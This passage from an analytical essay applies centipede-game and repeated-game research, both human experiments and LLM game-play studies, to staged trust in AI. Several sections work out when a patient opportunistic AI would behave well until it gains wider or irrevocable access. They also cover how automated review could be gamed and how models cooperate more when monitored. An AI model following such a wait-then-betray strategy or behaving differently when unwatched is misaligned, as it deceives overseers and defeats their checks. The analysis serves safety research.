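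Selfish calculation alone can't explain these results, because if everyone were selfish and knew that everyone else was too, a gift in round 1 couldn't affect round 2. Andreoni and Samuelson explain the pattern by supposing that many people want to cooperate if their partner is likely enough to do the same, and that people differ in how likely it has to be. Selfish players can then gain by imitating these cooperators in round 1.

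In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) compared gradual trust with all-or-nothing trust in an experiment with 684 students. In the gradual version, a sender chose no, low, medium or high trust. In the all-or-nothing version, the sender could choose only no trust or high trust. A receiver then either returned the trust or defaulted. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust. After each round, the game had a 75 percent chance of continuing and receivers' payoffs shrank by a third, which together gave receivers a weight d of 0.5.

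The waiting condition predicts when a selfish receiver should default. In the main version, receivers got 15 per round without trust. With trust, they got the following:

| Trust | Receiver returns it | Receiver defaults | Total value of defaulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 | 42 | 57 |
| Medium | 36 | 72 | 87 |
| High | 42 | 80 | 95 |

The last column adds 15 for the later rounds, assuming that the sender never trusts the receiver again. A receiver who honors low trust and expects medium trust next can get 22 + 0.5 × 87 = 65.5, which is more than the 57 from defaulting now, so it is better to wait. At medium trust, waiting for high trust is worth 36 + 0.5 × 95 = 83.5, which is less than the 87 from defaulting now, so the receiver should default. The payoff from defaulting rises by about half from low to medium trust, but by only 9 percent from medium to high.

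The students' behaviour was broadly consistent with this. Low trust was the most common opening choice in all four gradual games, at 54 to 69 percent. In the main game, human receivers returned 59 percent of low-trust opening offers, but only 29 percent of medium and 24 percent of high ones. Senders who followed the gradual equilibrium strategies earned more on average than those who did not.

But the option of gradual trust raised joint payoffs in only one of the four comparisons. There, three of the eight receivers were computers that always defaulted, and senders gained less from successful trust than in the main version. Gradual trust achieved 13 percent of the possible joint gain from full cooperation, compared with 1 percent for all-or-nothing trust. In the main version, gradual trust achieved 33 percent and all-or-nothing trust 46 percent, and the receivers bore most of the loss. The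 other two comparisons showed no clear difference in joint payoffs.

Starting small therefore protected people who faced many bad partners, but held back partners who would have returned high trust. A faithful AI is like the partners who were held back. Kartal and colleagues also found that receivers tended to return high trust more often when senders couldn't test them first. One explanation they offer is that receivers take testing as a sign that people expect default. Whether an AI reacts similarly depends on its training, so a developer can't assume that testing leaves its conduct unchanged.

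### When capability raises the prize

The stakes can rise even when an AI's permissions stay fixed. Suppose an agent may edit one company's code and nothing else. If its developer upgrades it, the new version may find security flaws that the old one missed or be better at hiding a harmful change. The agent's permissions are the same, but it could gain more by misusing them. G also rises when the agent gets better tools or when people store more valuable data in systems it can already reach.

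If such improvements raise the value of the same access by 20 percent a stage, an opportunist with a d of 0.9 has reason to wait even though the developer has granted nothing new. To expose it, the developer would have to cut the value of the model's permissions by more than 7 percent a stage, or improve security enough to have the same effect. Keeping the prize flat would take a cut of about 17 percent. If a developer stops expanding access but keeps upgrading the model, the prize can still rise fast enough for a patient opportunist to wait, and the developer may wrongly think it is running a long, safe trial.

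The length of a trial is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence it provides. Six months of good conduct by one version of an AI, with stable tools and permissions, is better evidence than six months of good conduct during which the developer upgraded the AI three times.

### Models that will soon be replaced

A model that expects its developer to replace it has less reason to wait. If there is a 70 percent chance of replacement before the next stage, and the model cares only about what it can do while in service, then d is at most 0.3. With b at 0, the next prize must be more than 3.3 times the current one to make waiting worthwhile. If the developer is certain to replace the model before the next stage, d is 0 and the current stage is the model's last, even if the developer plans to keep extending trust to later models for years. The developer might then offer the model something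 in return for cooperating, but a clean record up to that point would not show that the model would cooperate without the offer.

When models serve only briefly before being replaced, opportunistic ones betray earlier, when their access is usually narrower. A clean record is also stronger evidence that a model is trustworthy, but it isn't evidence about the successor that will receive the wider access.

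The old model's record is stronger evidence about its successor when the two are more likely to share motives. In the earlier example of a catastrophic final betrayal, the human began with a 50 percent belief that the AI was faithful, and good conduct raised this to the 95.5 percent needed for the widest access. Suppose a successor has an 80 percent chance of sharing the old model's motives, and the human's belief would return to 50 percent if it didn't share them. The human should then be 0.8 × 95.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 86.4 percent confident in the successor, which is too low for the widest access. Even if the old model's record had made the human 99.9 percent sure that it was faithful, the successor would need at least a 91 percent chance of sharing its motives to reach the threshold.

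Similar training makes an old model and its successor more likely to share motives. But it also gives an opportunistic old model more reason to wait if, like the AI in Bostrom's example, it wants a successor with similar goals to gain power. In that case, its d was high all along, and its good conduct is weak evidence about either model. A replaced model's record is most useful when the successor shares its motives and the old model did not care what the successor would do.

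Suppose an opportunistic model steals some money three months before it is due to be replaced, and its successor has the same motives but expects to stay in service for years. The successor may behave perfectly for now because it can gain more by waiting. The developer should not take the improvement as a sign that the problem is gone.

Repeated testing and replacement can also leave a developer with the opportunists that are hardest to detect. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 50 are faithful, 25 are impatient opportunists and 25 are patient ones. A trial with small stakes exposes the impatient ones, and the developer discards them. The share of faithful models rises from 50 to 67 percent, but the remaining opportunists are all patient, and repeating the same trial will not expose them.

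### How Anthropic's plan fares against the condition

Anthropic's constitution describes a plan to expand AI agency "incrementally" as trust grows. This fits the case for starting small, but the constitution doesn't specify how large the increments are or how quickly they follow one another, and the waiting condition depends on both. Claude can know about the plan because Anthropic uses the constitution in training.

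If a good record leads to faster expansion, an opportunistic model has a reason to build one. Relying more on the record therefore makes it less informative. The constitution's other ground for trust, direct checks on a model's intentions and abilities, avoids this problem as long as the model can't fake the results. A plan that responds to growing trust also resembles Watson's 1999 model more than his 2002 model, because the developer remains free to move faster once it feels confident, and an opportunist can hope that it will.

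The move from manual approval to automated review in Claude Code shows how hard it is to judge how much a step raises the stakes. What an opportunistic agent could gain by defecting may have grown very little if the automated check catches nearly everything a person would have caught, but it may have grown many times over if the agent can predict what the check will miss. The developer would have to estimate what a misaligned model could do with the new access, not just count the added permissions.

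The constitution sets one limit: Anthropic considers giving AIs irrevocable, high-stakes power a substantially further step, and wants to avoid taking it now where possible. Keeping power revocable reduces the most a model could gain by betrayal, so an opportunistic model has less reason to wait for a better chance. But a temporary limit only postpones the larger gain. Suppose irrevocable power were worth 100 times what a model could gain by betrayal today. A model that valued a gain one year away at 0.9 times the same gain now would be willing to wait up to 43 years for it. If the chance of being replaced lowered that weight to 0.5, the model would wait no more than six years.

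## How people play games with a known end

People who play centipede games for money rarely do what backward induction predicts. In McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 experiments, the first player ended the game on the first move in only 37 of 662 games (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, 2016). Most second players who reached the last move betrayed their partners, but a minority passed and gave up money they could have kept.

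### The first centipede experiments

The players were students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Pasadena City College. They sat at networked computers, kept the same role all evening and met each opponent only once, so they couldn't build a reputation with any opponent. In the four-move game, the payoffs were a tenth of those in the running example. The first player could take 40 cents at move 1, and the second could take $3.20 at move 4. The six-move game added two more moves, and the payoffs kept doubling. The results below combine the two colleges' figures from Ho and Su's *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games* (2010) and cover 281 games of each length.

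| Where the game ended | Four-move game | Six-move game |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 7% | 1% |
| Move 2 | 36% | 6% |
| Move 3 | 37% | 20% |
| Move 4 | 15% | 38% |
| Move 5 | – | 25% |
| Move 6 | – | 8% |
| Nobody took | 5% | 1.5% |

McKelvey and Palfrey also ran a four-move version with payoffs four times as high. The first player took at once in 15 percent of those games, according to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*. That is double the rate at lower stakes, but most first players still passed.

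Passing early paid well, even for a selfish player. In the ordinary four-move game, a first player who passed at move 1 and planned to take at move 3 could expect about $1.06, compared with 40 cents for taking at once. A second player who passed at move 2 and planned to take at move 4 could expect about $1.39 instead of 80 cents. Even at move 3, first players could expect about $2.18 from passing instead of $1.60 from taking, although the second player then took three times out of four. One participant left with $75 after less than an hour. According to Engineering & Science, someone who always took at the first move would have left with $7, including $3 for showing up.

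The students trusted each other less as they gained experience. Ho and Su compare the first and last rounds of the four-move game, each with fewer than 30 games. The share of games that reached move 4 fell from 34 percent to 6 percent. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the study and found that players came to take immediately somewhat faster than in the original. Even so, most games in the original experiment's last round got past move 1.

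McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results by supposing that 5 percent of players were altruists who always passed, and that selfish players imitated them. They also allowed for errors and for differences in what players believed. Of the 138 participants, nine passed at every opportunity and one took at every opportunity. Iriberri and colleagues point out that in the six-move game, a player who weights the partner's payoff at 2/9 and their own at 7/9 will always pass. Such a player values a partner's dollar at about 29 cents, the same value at which an AI honoured trust at move 4 of the running example.

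This explanation depends heavily on the errors. With 5 percent of players always passing and no errors, the reputation model predicts that 65 percent of four-move games end at move 2 and 5 percent reach move 4. In the laboratory, 36 percent ended at move 2 and 20 percent reached move 4. The model also predicts that no games end at move 1, but 7 percent did.

### When passing creates nothing

Mark Fey joined McKelvey and Palfrey to test the altruism explanation with a game in which passing doesn't increase the total. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (1996), the two shares start equal, and each pass moves a quarter of the smaller share to the larger one. If each share starts at 16, they become 12 and 20 after one pass and 9 and 23 after two. An altruist who wants to increase the total has no reason to pass, and a player who likes equal shares should take at move 1.

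More than half of the games still went past the first move, according to Engineering & Science. After that, players took much more readily than in the growing game, and every game ended early. As players gained experience, they came closer to taking immediately.

Fey and colleagues explained this with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players make mistakes, but make them less often when they would lose more, and allow for the mistakes of others. The model develops the idea behind Rosenthal's 1981 calculation. In the example with 16 each, a first player who passes at move 1 and plans to take at move 3 risks 4 to gain 7, which is worthwhile if the probability that the other player will pass is above 4/11, or about 36 percent. In the growing game, a 1 in 7 chance is enough. The same tendency to make mistakes therefore leads to much more passing when the total grows.

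The constant-sum experiment shows that people pass early even without an altruistic reason. It doesn't rule out altruism in the growing game, because keeping the total fixed removed the benefit that an altruist would have wanted to create. A player who would give up $1.60 so that a partner could gain $5.60 might well refuse if the partner would gain only what the player lost.

### Chess players who stopped and chess players who didn't

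Chess players routinely work backward from possible positions, so they might be expected to use backward induction in the centipede game. In *Field centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009), highly ranked players played the game at tournaments, and 69 percent of first players stopped immediately, including all 26 grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (Causal Methods, 2020), a teaching page based on the experiment's data, shows that 33 of the 44 first players with the next two highest titles also stopped immediately.

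Palacios-Huerta and Volij then paired chess players and students in a laboratory. *Field Centipedes*, the working-paper version, reports that students who faced chess players stopped at the first move about ten times as often as students who faced one another. The difference must have come from what the students expected the other player to do, since facing a chess player didn't make them better at reasoning. Chess players were less likely to stop at the first move against students than against other chess players.

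Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the tournament experiment in Chicago and Philadelphia and got almost the opposite result. In their six-move game, the first player could take $4 at move 1 and would get $256 if both players passed every time. Only 4 of 102 first players took the $4, and none of the 16 grandmasters among them did.

The same players also played a race to 100, which tests backward reasoning without requiring trust. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to any multiple of 10 can force a win. In 57 percent of pairs, one player reached 10 and made no mistakes from then on. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on. Only 13 percent of pairs solved this version at the first move, which suggests that even experts in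 backward reasoning need a pattern they can recognise.

Skill in the race did not predict early stopping in the centipede game. Of the fifteen players who made no mistakes in either version of the race, ten moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the centipede game is a poor test of whether people can reason backward, because someone who reasons backward perfectly may still have good reasons to pass.

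The two studies are easier to reconcile if players' expectations of each other matter more than their skill. In both, passing at move 1 earns more on average than stopping if the other player has more than a 1 in 7 chance of passing at move 2. In Levitt's Chicago study, second players passed at that move 90 percent of the time, so first players who passed earned $44.85 on average, about $40 more than the $4 for stopping. In Palacios-Huerta and Volij's tournament data, 11 of the 44 titled players below grandmaster passed at move 1. Eight got $2 and three got $16, an average of $5.82. That is still more than $4, but eleven games are too few to show that stopping was a mistake. A player there who expected others to stop would have lost little by stopping too.

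It is less clear why the two groups expected such different things. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, for example by agreeing on draws or on how to share prize money. But that is probably true of players outside the United States too. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew they were facing other chess players, whereas Levitt's probably assumed it. Levitt's pairs also played several games together, though they didn't know this in advance and the order of the games made little difference to how they played the centipede game. None of this seems enough to explain the gap between 69 percent and 4 percent.

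One of Levitt's grandmasters, whose game reached the last move, gave trust rather than calculation as the reason for continuing. The grandmaster regarded the other player as a friend, but would have stopped against an enemy who might use the money to do harm.

### Four explanations and what each predicts at the last move

Economists explain passing by limited depth of reasoning and by learning, as well as by altruism and error. In a level-k model, each player assumes that the others reason one step less and chooses the best response to them. Ho and Su start with an imaginary level-0 player who always passes.

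In the four-move example, a level-1 human expects the AI to pass throughout, and so passes at both moves, hoping to get 64. A level-1 AI expects the same of the human and plans to take at move 4. A level-2 human foresees that and plans to take at move 3. A level-3 AI foresees the human's plan and takes at move 2, and a level-4 human takes at move 1. Ho and Su's best estimate put 27 percent of the Caltech students at level 1, 35 percent at level 2, 23 percent at level 3 and the rest at higher levels. In their model, a low level doesn't necessarily mean low ability, because a player who could reason further might sensibly expect that others won't.

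Players in this model learn slowly. Suppose a player starts out believing that others always pass, and gives that belief as much weight as one observed game. After six games against people who take at the last move, the belief has 1/7 of the total weight, and the player begins to take one move earlier. The next step back takes another 42 games, and later steps take longer still. Ten rounds in a laboratory are therefore far too few to show where play would settle.

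*Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) models players who learn by trying each plan against randomly chosen opponents and keeping whichever earned the most. An AI that learned this way might get 16 by passing throughout against a human who passes at move 3, then get 4 when it plans to take at move 4 but meets a human who takes at move 3. It would conclude that passing throughout is better, although taking at move 4 always earns more when play gets that far. When players try each plan once, almost everyone passes until the last few moves, however long the game is. If everyone initially takes on the first move, a few cooperative players are enough to disrupt that pattern.

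The four explanations all predict early passing, but they differ about the last move.

| Explanation | Why a player passes early | What happens at the last move |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | The partner's gain is worth the cost or the risk | Altruists pass, however well they understand the game |
| Error | The player slips, or expects the other player to slip | Some pass by mistake, but fewer as the cost rises |
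| Limited depth of reasoning | The player expects the other to look less far ahead | Everyone takes, because this requires no prediction |
| Learning from a few trials | Passing has paid well so far | Some pass because of a lucky or misleading comparison |

Ho and Su accept that their model can't explain passing at the last move, and they add that no model with only self-interested players can. They are assuming that players choose correctly, since a selfish player could still pass by mistake. The explanation that works best for the early moves may therefore do little to explain the last one.

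Most of the evidence for limited reasoning and error comes from players' plans for a whole game. Iriberri and colleagues designed 16 different six-move games to distinguish the explanations, including some in which the total shrank or went up and down. Participants chose where they would stop in each game without learning what anyone else had done. In most of the games, only about 10 percent chose to take at the first move. Level-k reasoning explained some people's choices and error explained others', while altruism, dislike of inequality and similar preferences played a negligible role.

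Other researchers give motives more weight. Iriberri and colleagues report that Paul Healy asked players directly how they valued the outcomes and what they expected others to do, and found support for social preferences. In *Cooperation in repeated interactions* (2016), Krockow, Colman and Pulford reviewed more than two decades of centipede experiments and concluded that people cooperate often except in extreme conditions, and that concern for others is the strongest explanation. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of games. Healy used only games in which the total payoff grows, where a generous player can do the most good, while Iriberri and colleagues included many in which generosity achieves little.

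Results from the last move give some support to both error and altruism.

| Players | Games that reached the last move | Cost of passing there | Gain to the partner | Share who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, four-move game | 57 | $1.60 | $5.60 | 25% |
| Students, six-move game | About 27 | $6.40 | $22.40 | About 16% |
| Chess players, six-move game | 19 | $64 | $224 | 37% |

The error explanation predicts the fall from 25 to about 16 percent among the students, because a mistake cost four times as much in the longer game. The chess players' choices are harder to explain as errors. Passing cost them $64, and seeing this required no backward reasoning, yet 7 of the 19 passed. Two of those seven had made no mistakes in either race to 100. Levitt and colleagues think social preferences may have contributed. Nineteen games are too few for a precise estimate, but expert chess players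 are unlikely to have overlooked the difference between $128 and $64 so often.

### Experience in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Economists have mostly used the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma to study whether people eventually stop cooperating as they gain experience over a long series of games. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the evidence as still inconclusive after more than half a century of experiments. They reanalysed earlier studies and ran a new one. Contrary to backward induction, the payoffs had a large effect on how much people cooperated at first. As people gained experience, they tended to cooperate until a round they had chosen, provided their partner also cooperated, and that round gradually moved earlier. This happened with every set of payoffs they examined, but with some the change was so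 slow that a short experiment could miss it.

Payoffs affect how sure you need to be that your partner will defect before it is worth defecting first. Suppose you plan to cooperate until the last round and defect there, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. If your partner also plans to defect in the last round, defecting one round sooner gains you 2, because you get 5 instead of 3 in that round. If your partner would have cooperated to the end, you lose 2, because you get 5 and then 1 instead of 3 and then 5. Defecting sooner is therefore worthwhile if you think your partner is more likely than not to defect in the last round. If a lone defector got only 3.5 instead of 5, you would need to be more than 80 percent sure.

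The corresponding figure in the four-move centipede game is 6/7, or about 86 percent, because the human at move 3 gains so much if the AI honours trust. Ho and Su's model therefore predicts that cooperation unravels faster in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, it has players taking one game to stop believing that others will cooperate to the end and two more to take the next step, compared with 6 and 42 in the centipede game. Trust extended in stages should also unravel slowly when continuing brings large benefits, even if both sides think betrayal is fairly likely.

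People who cooperate in the early rounds of a game with a known end seem to know that cooperation may break down later. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do, and the players' answers were generally accurate. Players also expected behaviour to change differently in games with a known end than in games without one.

Unravelling may also stop before it reaches the first round. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games each over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, and then its timing stabilized. About 40 percent of the players kept cooperating with cooperative partners even when defecting first would have earned them more. In the paper's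 learning model, a large enough minority of such players can stop unravelling permanently, because selfish players then do better by waiting than by defecting ever earlier.

The steady cooperators in that experiment protected the early rounds for everyone, but the selfish majority still defected near the end. The cooperators also had many different partners, so they often met people like themselves. A company that depends on a single AI model deals with the same motives every time, so it can't count on a cooperative minority to make up for bad ones.

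### Early trust is a poor guide to the last move

Which of the two Pasadena colleges looks more cooperative depends on whether one counts early or late passes. In the four-move game, Caltech students ended 49 percent of games at the first two moves, compared with 39 percent at Pasadena City College. But when a game reached move 4, Caltech students passed 39 percent of the time and Pasadena City College students only about 16 percent. The Caltech figure for move 4 comes from just 23 games, so the true gap could be much smaller.

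For trust in AI, what the second player does at move 4 matters most, because the AI is the second player in the running example. Among the students, second players passed at move 2 in about 61 percent of the games that got there, and at move 4 in 25 percent. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 15 percent of second players would have passed at both moves given the chance. This assumes that a first player's choice at move 3 didn't depend on who the second player was, which is reasonable because the players were anonymous. Seeing a second player pass at move 2 should therefore have raised a first player's confidence that the same player would pass at move 4 from 15 to only 25 percent.

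In the running example, a 25 percent chance that the other player passes on the last move is enough to justify passing at move 3 when the final betrayal is mild. But no last-move passing rate in these experiments comes near the 95.5 percent the human needs when the betrayal is catastrophic. People do well by trusting strangers in centipede games partly because a betrayal costs them little.

A capable AI would be less likely than a tired student to pass at the last move by mistake, and limited reasoning doesn't explain why anyone would pass there. Whether the AI passes would therefore depend on its motives. The chess players who gave up $64 show that skilled reasoners can honour trust at the end, but their motives came from human upbringing and friendships, which an AI doesn't share.

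### What small cash stakes can't show

Higher stakes seem to make people take sooner, though not always. In McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment, quadrupling the payoffs doubled how often people took immediately. In *Equilibrium Play and Adaptive Learning in a Three-Person Centipede Game*, Rapoport and colleagues (2003) found that play came much closer to backward induction when three people played repeatedly for unusually high stakes. That result may not carry over to a human and a single AI, because a third player gives each pass one more chance to go wrong. But in Levitt's game, where a pair could share $320, hardly anyone stopped at once.

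Cooperation depends on how the payoffs are structured as well as on their size. *Competitive centipede games* (Krockow, Pulford and Colman, 2015) found that players cooperated less when the final payoffs were zero rather than positive, and when inequality between the players was high rather than moderate. This suggests that people become more careful when cooperating to the end could leave them with nothing. However, even these players could not lose anything they had owned before the experiment.

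None of the participants could lose their livelihood or their freedom, and most knew they would never have to live with the consequences of trusting the wrong person. A laboratory also cannot offer the second player lasting power. A student who takes $3.20 at move 4 goes back to a life with friends, laws and future employers, and habits that serve people well in that life may explain some of the generosity at the last move. An AI that had permanently escaped human control would have no such life to go back to.

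## How AI systems behave when a game is about to end

In the last round of a ten-round game, some language models defect every time, while others cooperate about as often as in the ninth. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. The prompts stated the total number of rounds and the current one, so a model could always recognise the last round.

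### Three patterns in the last round

The table shows how often nine of these models cooperated in ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, in which players can pay into a pot that benefits the whole group.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
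| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso defines three categories. A model shows "terminal-value cooperation" if it cooperates more than half the time in round 10, as three of the four larger Claude models did. It shows "strategic exploitation" if it cooperates more than half the time in round 9 but less than 10 percent of the time in round 10, as Gemini 3 Pro did. It shows "unconditional defection" if its cooperation rate stays below 20 percent throughout, as GPT-5 Nano's did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits none of these categories. Strictly, neither do GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost stopped cooperating in round 10 but had cooperated too rarely in round 9 to qualify as strategic exploitation.

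In round 9, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at almost the same rate, 56 and 54 percent. In round 10, Opus cooperated 57 percent of the time and Gemini never did. The two models had pooled, so their behavior in round 9 gave almost no warning that Gemini would defect in round 10. GPT-5 Nano was far less cooperative than either, but a developer extending trust in stages would have the least to fear from it, because it would defect at the first small grant of access.

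Opus 4.6's 57 percent cooperation rate in round 10 is consistent with a model that copies its opponent's last move and ignores the ending. The larger Claude models played only against simple programs, including one that always defected. Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in 57 percent of round 10 games if about 59 percent of its opponents had just cooperated. The figure therefore doesn't imply a 43 percent chance that Opus 4.6 will betray a cooperative partner at the end. It also rests on only 72 games, and the difference between rounds 9 and 10 amounts to a single game.

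Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, since fairness and mutual benefit appear in their written reasoning even in the last round, but accepts that they may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction to such choices. The last choice requires no backward induction, however, so a model that cooperates there either prefers to cooperate or gives no weight to the ending. An experimenter could try to find out which by pointing out, just before the last choice, that nobody can punish defection any more. A model that prefers to cooperate would still do so, while one that had overlooked the ending might defect.

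Gemini 3 Pro's pattern resembles the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player cooperates until near the end. Its written reasoning also fits, since it often mentions trust and reputation through round 9 and discusses strategy and defection more in round 10. But an AI that works out its best move afresh in each round would produce the same pattern without having planned anything in round 1. The partner loses the same amount either way, but the difference matters to a developer because asking the AI about its intentions early in the game would reveal a plan only if it had one.

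### Cooperation without attention to the ending

Last-round cooperation can come from inattention to the game's ending, as tests of smaller models show. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, at six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Groups of four played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. People in the same game start by contributing about half their tokens and then give about 0.9 fewer tokens each round, but the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size.

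The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a fixed length. But when the prompt pointed out the last round, the model still contributed its usual amount under all but one of the randomness settings. Teo concludes that the model recalls a way of playing that goes with the type of game, rather than working out what to do from its position in that game.

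Cooperation of this kind is no sign of good faith, and it could disappear in a more capable successor that takes the last round into account. Teo thinks Affonso's larger models may already do so. Opus 4.6 is less likely than a small Qwen model to have been unable to reason about the ending, but it may still not have done so.

### Swings between one model and the next

If cooperation changes as much between versions as Affonso found, a good record with one model is weak evidence of how its replacement will behave. Across all rounds and cooperation games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50 percent (GPT-4o Mini) to 39 percent (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6 percent (GPT-5 Mini). The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8 percent in version 2.0 to 57 percent in version 3, but among Google's larger models it fell from 56 percent (Gemini 3 Pro) to 36 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

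Some of the reported differences are partly due to how the models were tested. Affonso describes a 33-fold fall at OpenAI, but that compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The fall from one Mini model to the next is eightfold, which is still large. The cheaper models also played against one another, while most of the larger ones played only against fixed programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 cooperated 72 percent of the time. However, Haiku's partner had just defected in about half of those decisions, compared with little more than a quarter for Opus. Haiku cooperated less even after a partner had cooperated (69 percent against 93), but the gap in the overall rates exaggerates the difference.

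OpenAI's larger models also changed quickly between releases in how they played the centipede game. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, had eight models play two versions of the game, each with six moves. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 with each pass, and a player who takes gets three quarters of it. If the player with the last move passes, both players get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other. GPT-5.1 passed at every move of the equal-shares version, including the last, where taking would have earned it more. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, passed at the first two moves and took at every move from the third on.

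In the AI's position in the four-move example, GPT-5.4 would honour trust at move 2 and exploit it at move 4, as a patient opportunist would. But Saponara and colleagues turned reasoning off and read each choice from the probabilities of the model's first word or symbol, so they measured an immediate inclination rather than a plan. Some of the models that seemed to play strategically may also not have understood the game. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B chose to take at most moves, as backward induction recommends, yet they did very badly on the comprehension test given to human participants.

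The same experiment casts doubt on whether these models have fixed types. When the prompt told a model that it had made generous choices in an earlier task, it usually became less likely to take, and the more generous the supposed choices were, the more it passed. Saponara and colleagues also measured each model's own generosity with a standard questionnaire. The scores changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, and they did not predict how the models played. The earlier calculations assumed faithful and opportunistic types with stable payoffs. If a few sentences can move a model from one type towards the other, a developer needs to know how the model will behave under the instructions it will actually receive at the last stage, including any that an outsider inserts.

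The newest GPT, Claude and Gemini models in these experiments were all available by April 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Because the results vary this much, they are better evidence of how much models can differ than of how a current model would play.

### What reasoning does to cooperation

A one-round game consists only of a last round. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma 100 times each. They compared models trained to reason at length before answering with similar models that answer immediately.

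| Developer | Answers at once | Cooperated | Reasons first | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 3 | R1 | 0 |

The models in each pair may differ in ways other than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason step by step. Its cooperation rate in a one-shot public goods game fell from 96 percent with no intermediate steps to 33 percent with fifteen. Reasoning itself therefore reduced cooperation, at least in this model.

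The effect largely disappears in repeated games. In Affonso's three comparable pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40 percent of the time with or without extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 27 percent of the time with it and 29 percent without, and DeepSeek's reasoning model was slightly more cooperative than its counterpart. A likely explanation is that a model that calculates its own advantage often has reason to cooperate in the early rounds of a repeated game, but not in a single-round game. If so, better reasoning would widen the gap between a selfish model's behavior in the middle of a relationship and its behavior at the end.

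Reasoning models can also reduce a group's earnings. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds of a public goods game, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by contributing less, and GPT-4o gradually cut its contributions in response.

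### Unravelling among groups of agents

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cooperation gradually unravels in groups of five copies of a small open model, as it does among people who play many finitely repeated games. Every pair played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and the whole cycle then repeated. Players saw the group's past totals of cooperation and defection, but not who had done what.

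The breakdown was less orderly than in human groups. Models often defected early or switched back and forth, so first defections did not clearly spread backward from the last round. The written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B, suggests why. In a related test, it calculated the expected payoff of a single round, found that defecting was better, and defected as early as round 3, as if that round were the last. This reasoning doesn't depend on expecting the other side to defect in the last round, so the early defections it leads to aren't unravelling in the game-theoretic sense.

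Jung and colleagues added a sentence reminding the models that maximising the payoff of one round may not give the highest total over the game. With this reminder, the reasoning model they tested cooperated more and defected later, while the non-reasoning model changed little. Prompting two of the five players to cooperate steadily also made the remaining players more cooperative in groups of reasoning models, with a smaller effect in groups of non-reasoning models. Short-sighted defection therefore seems easy to reduce with instructions, but a reminder to think about the whole game gives players no reason to cooperate in its last round.

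Jung and colleagues also varied whether choices would be public. Reasoning models cooperated about 12 percentage points more often when the prompt said that future partners would see their choices, compared with 4 points for the other models. In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a partner with the best possible reputation than against one whose reputation was slightly worse. A developer who sees only monitored work could therefore overestimate how cooperative such a model is when unmonitored.

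### People playing against an AI

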